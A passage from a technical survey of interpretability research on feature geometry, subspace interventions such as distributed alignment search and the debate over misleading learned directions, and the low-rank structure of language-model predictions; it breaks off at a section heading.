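The reply is that the model can add the "tiny" direction to the elephant vector. With overlaps of about 0.14, "elephant" would stay clearly readable, and the size reading would be the usual value for an elephant plus the change. The model can't set all 50 attributes freely and still recognise the animal, but random directions wouldn't allow this either. By the k² bound, the number of features that can be reliably active together grows only as the square root of the dimension, which is about seven for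 50 dimensions. Even if we call the attributes basic, part of the network still responds to one special combination of them, and a description that lists only attributes would leave this out.

The example would also work if the animals had labels. With 50 more dimensions for random labels, each animal's representation would be partly a set of attributes and partly a direction of its own, but the network could still read the same activation in two ways. Scherbakov and colleagues' measurements look more like this version, since the median concept has a third of its energy outside the six shared modes. The measurements do not show that a model reads both the modes and the individual concepts. Showing that would take experiments on the layers that use them.

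### Why features lie where they do

Researchers find that the arrangement of features reflects how their meanings are related. Weekdays lie around a circle in order, and mediation overlaps strongly with consensus. This does not fit the simplest account of superposition, in which a model places features wherever there is room and one set of nearly perpendicular directions is as good as another. Overlap would then be an unwanted side effect, unrelated to what the features mean.

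Li, Michaud and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. They grouped autoencoder features by how often the features were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, without using their directions. One group was active mostly on code and mathematics. Features in the same group pointed in similar directions far more often than expected by chance. We would expect the opposite if models arranged features only to limit interference, because features that are active together interfere the most. But a stretch of 256 tokens is long enough that two features in the same group may rarely be active on the same token. An autoencoder can also produce similar directions itself, because its penalty on active entries encourages it to give a common combination of features its own entry, which lies near each of them.

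Suppose an autoencoder gave us an exact description of every feature and of when it is active. We could then build a new activation space by assigning each feature a random direction. It would contain the same features as the original, but Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to "tomato". Any later layer that relied on such closeness would stop working. The list of features therefore leaves out how close their directions are to each other, which the model may need. A full table of the directions would restore this information, but it would contain millions of numbers and explain very little.

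The overlaps between all pairs of feature directions determine their whole arrangement, apart from a rotation. A defender of superposition would therefore be right, in one sense, to answer that the missing information is only the correlations between features. But this doesn't explain why the overlaps have the values they do. Karkada and colleagues' work on word frequencies partly explains them for months and years. No comparable theory covers features in general, and different families of features may turn out to have separate explanations.

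Directions may also be the wrong starting point. If a model simply placed texts with similar meanings close together, texts about boats would form one cluster and texts about blue things another, with blue boats near both. A sparse autoencoder could find a direction for each cluster and reconstruct the activations well, even if the model never used those directions. Some researchers have responded by building dictionaries whose units are subspaces rather than directions. But good reconstruction alone can't establish that a model uses a dictionary's units, whether they are directions or subspaces.

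## Finding the subspace a task uses, and testing that it is the right one

Researchers change a model's activations as it runs to test whether its computation for a task uses only a few dimensions. These experiments can mislead, because changing activations within a subspace can change the answer even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace to produce it.

### Keeping, removing and copying a subspace

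Let U be a projection matrix as before, with columns that span the subspace, and let μ be the average activation over some neutral text. Keeping only the subspace means replacing each activation h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

If the model can still do the task, the subspace is sufficient. Removing the subspace means replacing h with

μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the model then fails, the subspace is necessary.

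A subspace can pass the test for sufficiency but fail the one for necessity, or the reverse. If a model stores a fact in two subspaces and needs only one of them, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A subspace that records the language of a question may be necessary for answering it, but it isn't sufficient, because the answer depends on more than the language. Removal tests also need control tasks, because removing a subspace the model uses to produce any words at all would ruin every task.

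Neither test reveals what the subspace represents. For that, researchers use an interchange intervention, a kind of activation patching. They run the model on a base input and a source input, then copy only the contents of the subspace from source to base:

h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base).

If the subspace represents the month, the model should now answer the base question as if the question mentioned the source's month but were otherwise unchanged.

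### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce it with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Each input is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two hidden values:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

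It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.88.

Suppose p is false and q is true in the base, and both are true in the source. Copying p from the source should change the answer to "true". But copying only h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Neither hidden value represents p by itself, because the hidden vector equals p times (0.94, 0.34) plus q times (−0.34, 0.94). These two directions are the ordinary axes turned by 20 degrees. Copying along (0.94, 0.34) changes p alone and raises the sum to 1.88.

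In a larger network, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS searches for it:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task with a named intermediate variable, such as whether two objects are equal.
2. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions k.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, use the algorithm to work out the right answer if the variable had its source value and everything else stayed as in the base.
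4. Start with a random rotation. Rotate both activations, copy the first k coordinates from source to base, rotate back and run the rest of the model.
5. Measure the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the answer from step 3 a low probability. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce it, leaving the model's weights fixed, and repeat from step 4.
6. Count how often the model gives the answer from step 3, preferably on new pairs. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

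A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions, so that nobody has to choose k by hand.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that takes four objects and decides whether (w = x) = (y = z). The best subspaces for the two inner equalities reached 100 per cent accuracy on the pairs used in the search. Matching the equalities to individual neurons instead gave at most 73 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

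A perfect score does not prove that the model has computed the variable. The researchers also studied a version of the language model BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", with 100 per cent accuracy. A second search inside this subspace split it into one part for each word, with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words, and copying them also copied their relation. The same check on the equality network did no better than chance, so that network seems to have computed equality.

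They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers take this as a sign that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The rise in accuracy is also a reason for caution with wide models, where the search has many more directions to choose from.

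### A two-dimensional subspace for logic

DAS needs an algorithm to look for. The minimal viable subspace method, which Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) present in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, needs only a task. It searches for the lowest rank at which a model can still do the task after losing everything outside the subspace at one layer. For a prompt x, let p(t) be the model's normal probability for next token t, and let p_U(t) be the probability after the keep-only projection. The method chooses U to minimise the average over prompts of

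Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / p_U(t)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The training doesn't require correct answers because its target is the model's normal predictions, including its mistakes. The projection applies to every token in the prompt.

Kean and Boix-Adsera searched at 15 depths in each of two models, Qwen3-8B (36 layers, 4,096 dimensions) and Gemma-4-12B (48 layers, 3,840 dimensions). The models had to judge one-step arguments and reply "1" for valid or "2" for invalid. For a rule "if A, then B", the arguments took four forms.

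| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes |
| Not A | Not B | No |
| B | A | No |
| Not B | Not A | Yes |

To determine whether an argument is valid, the model has to combine two facts, which half of the rule the second premise mentions and whether the premise denies that half.

A rank-2 subspace was enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and a rank-1 subspace was enough at layer 21 of Gemma. The researchers tested these subspaces on arguments with new content, new ways of stating the rule, and invented words. Average accuracy across the two models was 97 to 99 per cent with the models unmodified, 96 to 99 per cent with only the subspace kept, and 50 to 51 per cent with the subspace removed. The training did not involve removing the subspace, so this drop is a separate result.

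Control tasks showed the opposite pattern. Removing the subspace had little effect on general knowledge questions, word-list recall, multiplication, or a written version of the Stroop test, in which the model must name a word's ink colour and ignore the word. Keeping only the subspace reduced accuracy on these tasks to chance or below. Accuracy can fall below chance because a reply outside the permitted answers counts as wrong. Removing the subspace also barely changed predictions for ordinary text, while keeping only the subspace changed them a great deal.

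Another test used chains of deductions about invented categories. Both interventions lowered accuracy, so the subspace seems to matter for longer reasoning but is not enough for it.

Earlier layers generally needed higher ranks. The ranks found are upper bounds, because the search can miss a smaller subspace that works. In Qwen, the search initially stalled between layers 6 and 14 at a loss of about 0.69, or ln 2, the loss expected if the model gave "1" and "2" equal probability. The researchers link the problem to massive activations. From layer 6 onwards, a single coordinate held 99.98 per cent of the variance. When they reserved two of the subspace's dimensions for extreme coordinates, the loss at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.0034. Gemma had no comparable coordinate, but the rank it needed also fell with depth, so this problem can't explain the whole trend.

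### Inference or a stored verdict

The small rank measures how much information has to pass through a layer, which may be far less than the model needed to produce it. One direction can hold "valid or invalid" because it is a single yes-or-no fact. After the projection at layer 21 of Gemma, the later layers receive only one number per token and can no longer use the premises. Most of the inference must therefore have happened in earlier layers, where the measured ranks were higher.

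The architecture makes a low rank almost inevitable close to the output because, apart from a rescaling, the difference between the scores for "1" and "2" depends on only one direction of the final activation. The more informative result is that so few dimensions are enough as early as about 60 per cent of the way through Qwen and less than halfway through Gemma.

The evidence suggests that Qwen's rank-2 subspace stores a verdict on whether an argument is valid. A straight line within the subspace separates valid arguments from invalid ones, and linear probes could already detect validity almost perfectly by the layer before it, layer 21. The evidence is less clear in Gemma. Its rank-2 subspace, from around layer 21, groups arguments by their logical form, and probes became nearly perfect only at layer 24, so later layers may still have to convert the form into a verdict.

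Another possibility is that the subspace only records which label to print. Most of the control tasks also used the labels "1" and "2", and removing the subspace at the middle layers left their accuracy largely intact, so it can't be a channel that every such answer passes through at that depth. Kean and Boix-Adsera also asked the same general knowledge questions with the labels "A" and "B", which changed normal accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, the subspace had become an output channel: removing the logic subspace cut accuracy to zero with "1" and "2" but had no effect with "A" and "B". The contrast was weaker in Gemma, where accuracy fell with every type of label.

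These controls leave two other explanations open. First, Qwen's logic subspace could be a label channel that other tasks use only in later layers. With only this subspace kept, the model could not tell sentences from nonsense until layer 26 or recall words until layer 30. If other tasks start using the channel that late, removing it at layer 22 would not affect them, even if logic already used it. Second, every argument came with the same instruction, in which "1" meant valid, so the experiment can't distinguish "this argument is valid" from "answer 1 to this kind of prompt". An interchange intervention could distinguish them by copying the two coordinates from a valid argument into a prompt that reverses the labels.

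### Concept and token subspaces in Llama-2-7b

If rank depends mainly on how many answers a model has to tell apart, tasks with many possible answers should need more than two dimensions. The concept and token matrices in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, which kept their accuracy when cut to rank 256, are an example. They come from the model's weights rather than from a search. For each attention head, the product of its output matrix O and value matrix V determines what the head copies from a token. This product has rank 128 at most. The concept matrix is the sum

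L = Σ OV

over 80 heads that copy the meanings of words. A token matrix uses 80 heads that copy exact tokens.

The test is word arithmetic. After multiplication by L, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should land nearest to "Beijing". The concept matrix raised accuracy from 47 per cent with raw activations to 80 per cent. The token matrix was better at changes in spelling, such as turning "dance" into "dancing" by analogy with "code" and "coding". Both matrices could make nouns plural, but only the token matrix could do this for verbs.

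Eighty heads of rank 128 can together fill 4,096 dimensions, and the full matrices do have full rank. Yet 256 dimensions, 6 per cent of the model's width, are enough to separate the words. That is many more than the logic task needed, as one would expect when the answer could be any of a large set of words. The evidence also differs from that for the logic task, because it comes from comparing vectors outside the model rather than from running the model without the other dimensions. It therefore doesn't show that the model relies only on these 256.

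### How a learned direction can mislead

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that a learned direction can control a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a feature is present and −1 if it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every input, and the output equals it. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Copying the whole source activation into the base leaves the output at 0, and so does copying either coordinate alone.

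Now copy along a direction v = (cos φ, sin φ). The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the size of this difference along v is 2 cos φ. Moving the base that far along v changes its second coordinate by

2 cos φ sin φ = sin 2φ.

The change is largest at 45 degrees, where the base becomes (0, 1) and the output rises to 1. A search that rewards changes in the output will therefore choose the diagonal direction. That direction appears to represent the feature and to control the output, even though the model never connects the feature to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "disconnected" and the second "dormant". No input produces the activation (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such departures from normal activations as a general problem for experiments of this kind.

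Keeping and removing the direction may not expose the mistake. In another of their examples, a network turns an input x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The signal passes through the third coordinate, but the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves that coordinate out, still passes both tests. Keeping only this direction gives (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is still x. Removing it gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is zero. In a linear network with no constant terms, the outputs from the kept part and the remainder always add up to the original output, so passing one test guarantees passing the other.

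The same effect appears in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives something to somebody, the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play almost no part. Its hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so its output matrix maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero.

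They used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the score gap between the correct and repeated names each intervention closed, and how often it changed the prediction to the repeated name. If an intervention closed more than 100 per cent of the gap, the repeated name scored higher than the correct one on average.

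| What they copied | Gap closed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

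The MLP direction depended mostly on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Replacing the MLP's weights with random ones produced a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect must therefore come from the layer's geometry rather than from anything the layer had learned.

The residual stream direction performed much better, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name-copying heads. The residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything later layers receive at that token must pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which divides activations into subspaces without labels, patches the residual stream partly for this reason. The logic subspaces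 in Qwen and Gemma are also in the residual stream.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Activations vary with the input in many directions, and nothing restricts this variation to directions that affect later layers. A direction that faithfully represents a feature will therefore usually have a component that doesn't affect them. They see finding such a component as a discovery about the network's geometry, not a sign that the method has failed.

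They demonstrate this with the network that outputs x. Everyone agrees that the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Copying along the second part alone produces only 20 per cent of the original effect, so the test Makelov and colleagues used would reject a good direction.

The effect is 20 per cent only if that part is left at its reduced length. If it is scaled to length one, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, the effect is 100 per cent. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also has an effect of 100 per cent with scaling, and 40 per cent without it, twice that of the good direction. So the test can't pick out the good direction in this network with or without scaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction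 between the two directions is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would swap their roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments, arguing that an intervention that changes 4.2 per cent of predictions has failed to find anything. They also warn that the score gap can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the intervention would close about half the gap without changing any answers. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. Closing 46.7 per cent of that gap would reduce the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one layer.

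In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answers about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues criticize this because such a direction may mean only "give the source's answer" and is unlikely to work for other facts.

The two groups' measurements for the names task agree closely. Wu and colleagues' own directions changed about 70 per cent of predictions in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Neither group thinks the MLP is important, but they disagree about how to interpret a learned direction that makes it seem important. Someone who saw only the 46.7 per cent figure would probably look for the feature in the wrong place, but could have noticed the problem from the −8 per cent figure for the whole layer.

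### Comparing the part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, and copying along a direction d of length one changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions is in the opposite direction.

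The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, its effect relative to the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

Copying only the component along the halfway direction has 1.5 times the effect of copying the whole activation at 60 degrees, and about 3.4 times the effect at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction still does, as in the two-dimensional example above. So a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being a purer version of the feature.

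Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models on 90 tasks. Just before the output, directions learned with the usual DAS loss had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median ratio of the two effects ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 across models. When they retrained from the same starting points with a loss based on matching the whole activation's effect, the learned directions came within a median of 3 per cent of that effect. The usual loss had therefore produced most of the excess.

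In six smaller models, the learned directions had larger effects at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations tested. At 4,300 locations, they changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no clear positive effect. Most of these changes were small: the median was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input. A map of where DAS succeeds will still include many locations that contribute almost nothing when the model runs normally.

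Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole space can reveal an inflated effect, but it does not show whether the direction is wrong. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorsed has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), while the misleading direction in their three-coordinate network has exactly the same effect as all three coordinates together.

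In English, the gender of a subject does not affect whether its verb is singular or plural. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless trained an intervention on Pythia 1B that made a plural verb more likely when they replaced the learned feature's value for "man" with its value for "woman". The intervention linked a direction that separates the genders to one that controls the number of the verb. Unlike the disconnected and dormant coordinates, both directions can have normal uses in the model, but the intervention was wrong to connect them. This result makes it harder to argue that every successful intervention reveals something about how a model computes.

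Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking example in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. They intervened on a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to represent whether to carry a one, and copying values along one of its dimensions usually changed the tens digit as expected. But removing both dimensions left accuracy at 98.8 per cent, about the same as removing two random ones, so the subspace could control the answer even though accuracy hardly depended on it. They treat this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally rely on the subspace to add, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

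Both examples used slightly more flexible maps than standard DAS, adding a linear transformation of two coordinates after the rotation. Rotations alone were less effective, although the researchers prove that rotations can produce the same problem under stricter conditions. More flexible maps make the problem worse, and the researchers cite earlier work establishing that, with arbitrary non-linear maps, any network can appear to implement any algorithm.

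Removing the logic subspaces reduced accuracy on the arguments to chance, so they passed the removal test that the carrying subspace failed. This is evidence against a purely parasitic feature, but a misleading direction can also pass this test, as in the three-coordinate network.

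## Low rank in a model's predictions

Low rank in a model's predictions can be studied by arranging its probabilities for many prompts in a table. Unlike finding the subspace a task uses, this does not require access to the model's activations. The network's last layer guarantees some of this low rank. It does not guarantee low rank in tables that cover longer continuations, but in trained models these tables are approximately low-rank too.

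### The softmax bottleneck

The logit of a token z is w_z·h, where h is the last hidden vector, with d entries, and w_z is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(z) = exp(w_z·h) / Σ exp(w_z′·h),

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Now stack the hidden vectors for many prompts as the rows of H, and the token vectors as the rows of W. The table of logits is HWᵀ, so its rank is at most d. Using log-probabilities instead subtracts one number from each row, which changes the rank by at most one.

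Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and suspected that it held models back. "Korea" often follows "North" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history, and they thought that capturing such dependence on context would take far more than the few hundred dimensions models then had. Averaging several softmax distributions removes the limit, and on one standard benchmark this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4.

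Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. If the token vectors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one and h points at one of them, that token's probability rises smoothly from an equal share towards 1 as h grows from zero, so some length of h gives the right value. But the next most likely tokens are always its neighbours on the circle, and with 50,000 tokens, h would have to be hundreds of millions of units long to bring the probability close to 1.

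Real models need many more than two dimensions, but perhaps no more than they already have. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that when output layers of restricted rank were trained on top of frozen models, performance suffered noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models and counted which tokens followed each one. A table of logits with rank 2,560 matched these frequencies much better than even the largest trained Pythia model did.

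This counts against the idea that language itself has too high a rank. However, the fit used a separate vector for every string, about 215 million adjustable numbers in total, and Izzo leaves open whether it would work as well for many more strings. Longer strings also tend to have only one continuation in the data, and a distribution with all its probability on one token is easy to reproduce at low rank.

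The bottleneck may do more harm during training. The error signal has one entry per token and must pass back through the same d-dimensional layer, which discards part of it. In five families of models, Godey and Artzi found that the discarded part was 95 to 99 per cent as long as the whole signal. Because the discarded and surviving parts are perpendicular, the surviving part was still 14 to 31 per cent as long as the whole. They also trained two-billion-parameter models that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 reached the rank-32 model's final loss with a sixteenth of the data.

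### The extended logit matrix

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extend the table beyond the next token. Their extended logit matrix has a row for each prompt, or history h, and a column for each pair of a continuation, or future f, and a next token z. The entry is

L(h, (f, z)) = log P(z | h, f) − the average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′,

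where P(z | h, f) is the probability of z after the history followed by the future. Subtracting the average cancels the softmax's normalising constant, which is not a linear function of the hidden vector. With an empty future, this is the ordinary table of logits. If the futures include every sequence up to some length, a single row contains all the information needed to continue that history to the same length.

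For a tiny example, suppose a model keeps track of a light. The only possible next tokens are "on" and "off", and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9. The right token's entry is then ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.10, and the wrong token's is −1.10. These are the columns for "on":

| History | Future: "It is now" | Future: "Sam flips the switch. It is now" |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on. | 1.10 | −1.10 |
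| The light is off. | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| The light is on. Sam flips the switch. | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| The light is off. Sam flips the switch. | 1.10 | −1.10 |

Every row is either the first row or its negative, so the matrix has rank one. A linear summary of the history therefore needs only one number, +1 or −1.

Suppose instead that the history contains a password, the future contains a guess, and the next token is "right" or "wrong", again with a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer. The next-token logits still vary along only one dimension. But in the columns for "right", each password's row has 1.10 for the matching guess and −1.10 for every other guess. With 1,000 passwords, no row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 1,000.

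The softmax bottleneck therefore can't explain a low rank in the extended matrix. It limits how logits differ from token to token, but not how they depend on the combination of history and future. Golowich and colleagues show that the rank of the extended matrix can grow exponentially with the length of the text, even if the next-token logits have rank one. The width of a transformer's activations doesn't limit the rank either, because later tokens can attend to the activations of all earlier ones rather than to a single summary vector.

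### Measurements in trained models

To build their matrix, Golowich and colleagues cut random 200-character Wikipedia passages in two. They used the first part of some as histories and the second part of others as futures, with up to 10,000 of each. The full matrix would have had about 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which left about 500,000 columns. They paired every history with every future, so nearly all the combined texts join fragments of unrelated passages.

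The singular values approximately followed a power law, with the ith value proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536. Most exponents were slightly above ½, including those for Llama, Gemma and Mamba (which is not a transformer) and those for scientific papers, code and mathematics. Matrices with as few as one-sixteenth of the entries gave nearly the same exponent.

The researchers also converted low-rank approximations back into probabilities and measured their KL divergence from the model's own. The divergence also fell as a power law between ranks 5 and 500. The approximations did better than a baseline that ignored the history and predicted from the future alone. This comparison matters because the future is the most recent text and probably determines much of the prediction.

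An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining, then rose slowly towards its final value. The effective rank of OLMo's final-layer activations collapses early and then grows, but it is unknown whether the two changes are connected.

Some of the structure seems to come from the text rather than from any one model. If one history's row is nearly a weighted sum of other rows, the same weights tend to work in other trained models, and also when the tokens of all the futures are shuffled into nonsense. Histories with similar rows often have related meanings. The closest match for a fragment about a Nigerian airstrip was one about a Canadian air base, though a fragment about airline deregulation matched one about Green parties.

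### A power law without a cut-off

An exponent of ½ is a threshold. The squared size of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, here proportional to

1 + 2^(−2α) + 3^(−2α) + …

If α is below ½, this sum grows without limit, and the number of directions needed for a close approximation grows in proportion to the matrix. If α is above ½, the sum approaches a finite total, so a fixed number of directions captures a given share of the matrix however large the matrix grows. Golowich and colleagues therefore expect a constant rank to be enough even for a matrix of all possible histories and futures.

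That constant could be very large, because 0.536 is close to ½. The table shows the share of the squared size that the strongest directions would capture if the power laws were exact. It excludes the largest singular value, which the researchers also excluded when fitting the exponents.

| Directions kept | α = 0.536, 10,000 rows | α = 0.536, unlimited rows | α = 0.374, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
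| 10 | 38% | 19% | 10% |
| 100 | 62% | 31% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 42% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 51% | 100% |

Capturing 90 per cent of the unlimited matrix would take about 40 trillion directions. The exponent tended to fall slightly as the researchers enlarged the matrix, and a drop of 0.04 would put OLMo-7b below the threshold. Making good predictions may take fewer directions than capturing the matrix, because large errors in the logits of very unlikely tokens barely change the probabilities.

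In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a similarly slow improvement with rank. The average absolute error in OLMo2-1b's logits fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. They also prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model of approximately low logit rank by querying its logits, but the guarantee requires the error to fall much faster than it did in their experiment.

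There is no natural cut-off, so any single figure for the rank depends on the accuracy chosen. Syla and Li (2026), in a set of MIT lecture notes called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, put the rank that captures much of the structure at about 10,000. This is far smaller than the number of possible prompts, but more than twice the width of Llama 3.1 8B. Such an approximation can still be useful. An ICML 2026 paper, also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, used the linear description to select ordinary training examples that gave models traits not mentioned in the examples.

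### Input-switched affine networks

A model with exactly low logit rank is equivalent to a much simpler kind of network. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed it to be easy to interpret. The network keeps a state s, a vector of d numbers, and updates it after each token z by

s_new = A_z s + b_z.

Each token has its own matrix A_z and vector b_z, and the logits for the next token are a linear function of the state plus a constant. No other step before the softmax is non-linear, so the logits are an exact sum of contributions from every earlier token. In a version that read one character at a time, the letters "reve" alone favoured an "r" next, as in "reverse". The contributions from the preceding word, "annual", changed the prediction to "n", as in "revenue".

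With about 1.3 million parameters, the network predicted Wikipedia text as well as standard recurrent networks did, at 1.58 bits per character. On a larger and more varied benchmark, it did worse than the best standard network that Foerster and colleagues trained, at 1.36 bits per character compared with 1.1.

Golowich and colleagues let the matrices depend on the position in the text as well as on the token. They prove that such a network with a d-dimensional state can reproduce a model exactly if and only if the extended logit matrix has rank at most d for every split of the text into history and future.

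One direction of the proof is short. Reading a future multiplies the state by a fixed sequence of matrices, so the logits after any future are a linear function of the state at the end of the history. That state has d numbers, so the rank is at most d.

For the other direction, we choose d histories of each length so that the row of any other history of that length is a weighted sum of their rows. These weights are the state. Adding a token z to each chosen history gives d longer histories, whose rows are weighted sums of the rows chosen for the next length. Those weights are the entries of the matrix A_z. In the example of the light, the state is +1 or −1, and "Sam flips the switch" multiplies it by −1.

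A model can keep track of many possible histories with few dimensions. To produce 20 random bits and then repeat them, it needs only 21 dimensions, although there are more than a million possible histories. Judging whether a guess matches a 20-bit password would take more than a million dimensions if the model were equally confident about every wrong guess, but only 21 if the logit for "right" fell by a fixed amount for each wrong bit. The rank therefore depends on how confident the model is, as well as on which answers it gives.

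A small state can also be hard to find. Suppose only some of many switches are connected to the light, and the reported result is sometimes wrong. Two dimensions are enough to represent this model, but computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can work out from examples alone which switches matter. Algorithms that can query the logits for prompts they choose avoid this obstacle.

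### What predictions reveal about features

If the extended logit matrix has rank d, the smallest linear summary of the past is a vector of d numbers, from which a linear function gives the logits after any future. This doesn't mean that the model stores such a vector. A non-linear summary can be far smaller. In the password example, the password is only 20 bits long, even when the linear summary needs a million dimensions. A feature that never affects the predictions adds nothing to the rank, however many dimensions it occupies in the activations.

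A model's predictions partly determine the geometry of its last hidden vectors. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem that if two models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's last hidden vectors into the other's. Such a map preserves rank, but it can stretch a circle into an ellipse and change the angles between features and the share of variance along each direction. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, many linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Neither result determines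 the geometry of earlier layers.

The theorem also fails when predictions are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models in which each hidden vector lies close to the vector of its most likely token, but the tokens are arranged differently around the space. Lengthening the token vectors pushes the probability of the most likely token towards 1 in both models, so their predictions become almost the same, yet no linear map connects their hidden vectors. The researchers found similar mismatches between trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. A low-rank approximation only nearly matches a real model's predictions, so even a very accurate one could have a different geometry from the model's last layer.

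## Low-rank fine-tuning and what it says about features

In fine-tuning, the change to each weight matrix can often have a very low rank, sometimes as low as one, with little loss of performance. The rank an update needs depends partly on how much information the training data supplies, on the training algorithm and on what the model could already do, so a low rank does not by itself show that the new behaviour depends on only a few features.

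### Training in random subspaces

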